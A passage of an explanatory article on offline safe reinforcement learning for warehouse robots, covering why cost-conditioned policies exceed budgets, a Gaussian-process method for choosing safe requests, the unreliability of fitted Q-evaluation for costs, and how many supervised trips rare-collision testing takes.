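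Requesting a lower cost doesn't reliably fix this. On eight navigation tasks, Haroon and Fleming found that these policies went over budget even when the requested cost was only a fifth of the budget. Cleaner data worked better, and on the four tasks with certified selections, retraining on them kept all 36 runs within budget.

Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, offer an explanation. They prove that the gap between request and result is at most proportional to

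$$\varepsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha_F}+2\right)H^2$$

where H is the number of steps, ε is an error term from the proof's assumptions, and α_F is a lower limit on how often the requested combination of reward and cost occurs in the log. If α_F falls from 10% to 1%, the limit becomes 8.5 times as large. Fast trips with very low cost are what a warehouse most wants to request, and they may also be the rarest in its log.

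### Measuring before asking for more

Wachi and colleagues propose a statistical safeguard that leaves the policy unchanged and adjusts the request. They start with a cautious request known to be safe, run the policy and measure its true reward and cost. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates values between measured points along with their uncertainty, then predicts the cost of other requests. The method tries a new request only if a cautious upper estimate is within the budget:

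$$\mu(z)+\alpha\,\sigma(z)\le b,\qquad \alpha=\sqrt{2\ln\frac{|Z|\,j^2\pi^2}{6\Delta}}$$

Here z is the request, μ and σ are the predicted cost and its uncertainty, and b is the budget. |Z| is the number of possible requests, j counts the measurements, π is the number 3.14, and Δ is the allowed chance of failure. With 100 possible requests and a Δ of 5%, the margin at the tenth measurement is about five times the uncertainty. (The full method also assumes that similar requests have similar costs.)

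Adding a multiple of the uncertainty resembles the safety margin from an ensemble, but this uncertainty comes from measured costs, so an error shared by several critics can't make it misleadingly small. Of the seven methods that Wachi and colleagues compared, only theirs stayed within budget on all nine tasks, and its reward was usually close to that of the unadjusted policy.

The guarantee covers only average cost, so rare collisions could still fit within the budget. It also depends on the Gaussian process modeling the true costs well, and the researchers warn that a small number of unsafe deployments may occur.

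### Estimating a policy's cost without running it

Engineers use off-policy evaluation to estimate a new policy's results from the old log and so try to avoid deploying it. One common method, fitted Q-evaluation, trains a bootstrapped critic for the fixed policy they want to test.

Most of the evidence is about rewards, and it is discouraging. *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Fellows, Wibault and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier study in which fitted Q-evaluation substantially overestimated rewards in several domains and gave no reliable sign of when to trust it. The settings for fitted Q-evaluation also had to be tuned on the real task, which defeats much of the purpose of evaluating offline. The paper's own method, which simulates the policy in several learned models of the environment, had less than a quarter of the average error.

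Cost estimates can be too high, although they would be too low if they behaved the same way. In *Constraint-Adaptive Policy Switching for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024), fitted Q-evaluation often put costs above the limit, and the resulting policy was too cautious to earn much reward. The same technique worked well for rewards, where it only had to rank actions. The direction of the error is therefore hard to predict, so an engineer can't correct for it with a fixed margin.

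Off-policy evaluation also takes the logged costs as given, so it inherits any mistakes that relabelling has introduced.

Supervised trips with the finished policy avoid this problem, but ruling out rare dangers still takes many trips. After 300 trips without a collision, the true rate could still be about 1%. Showing that collisions happen less than once in 2,000 trips would take about 6,000 trips without a collision.
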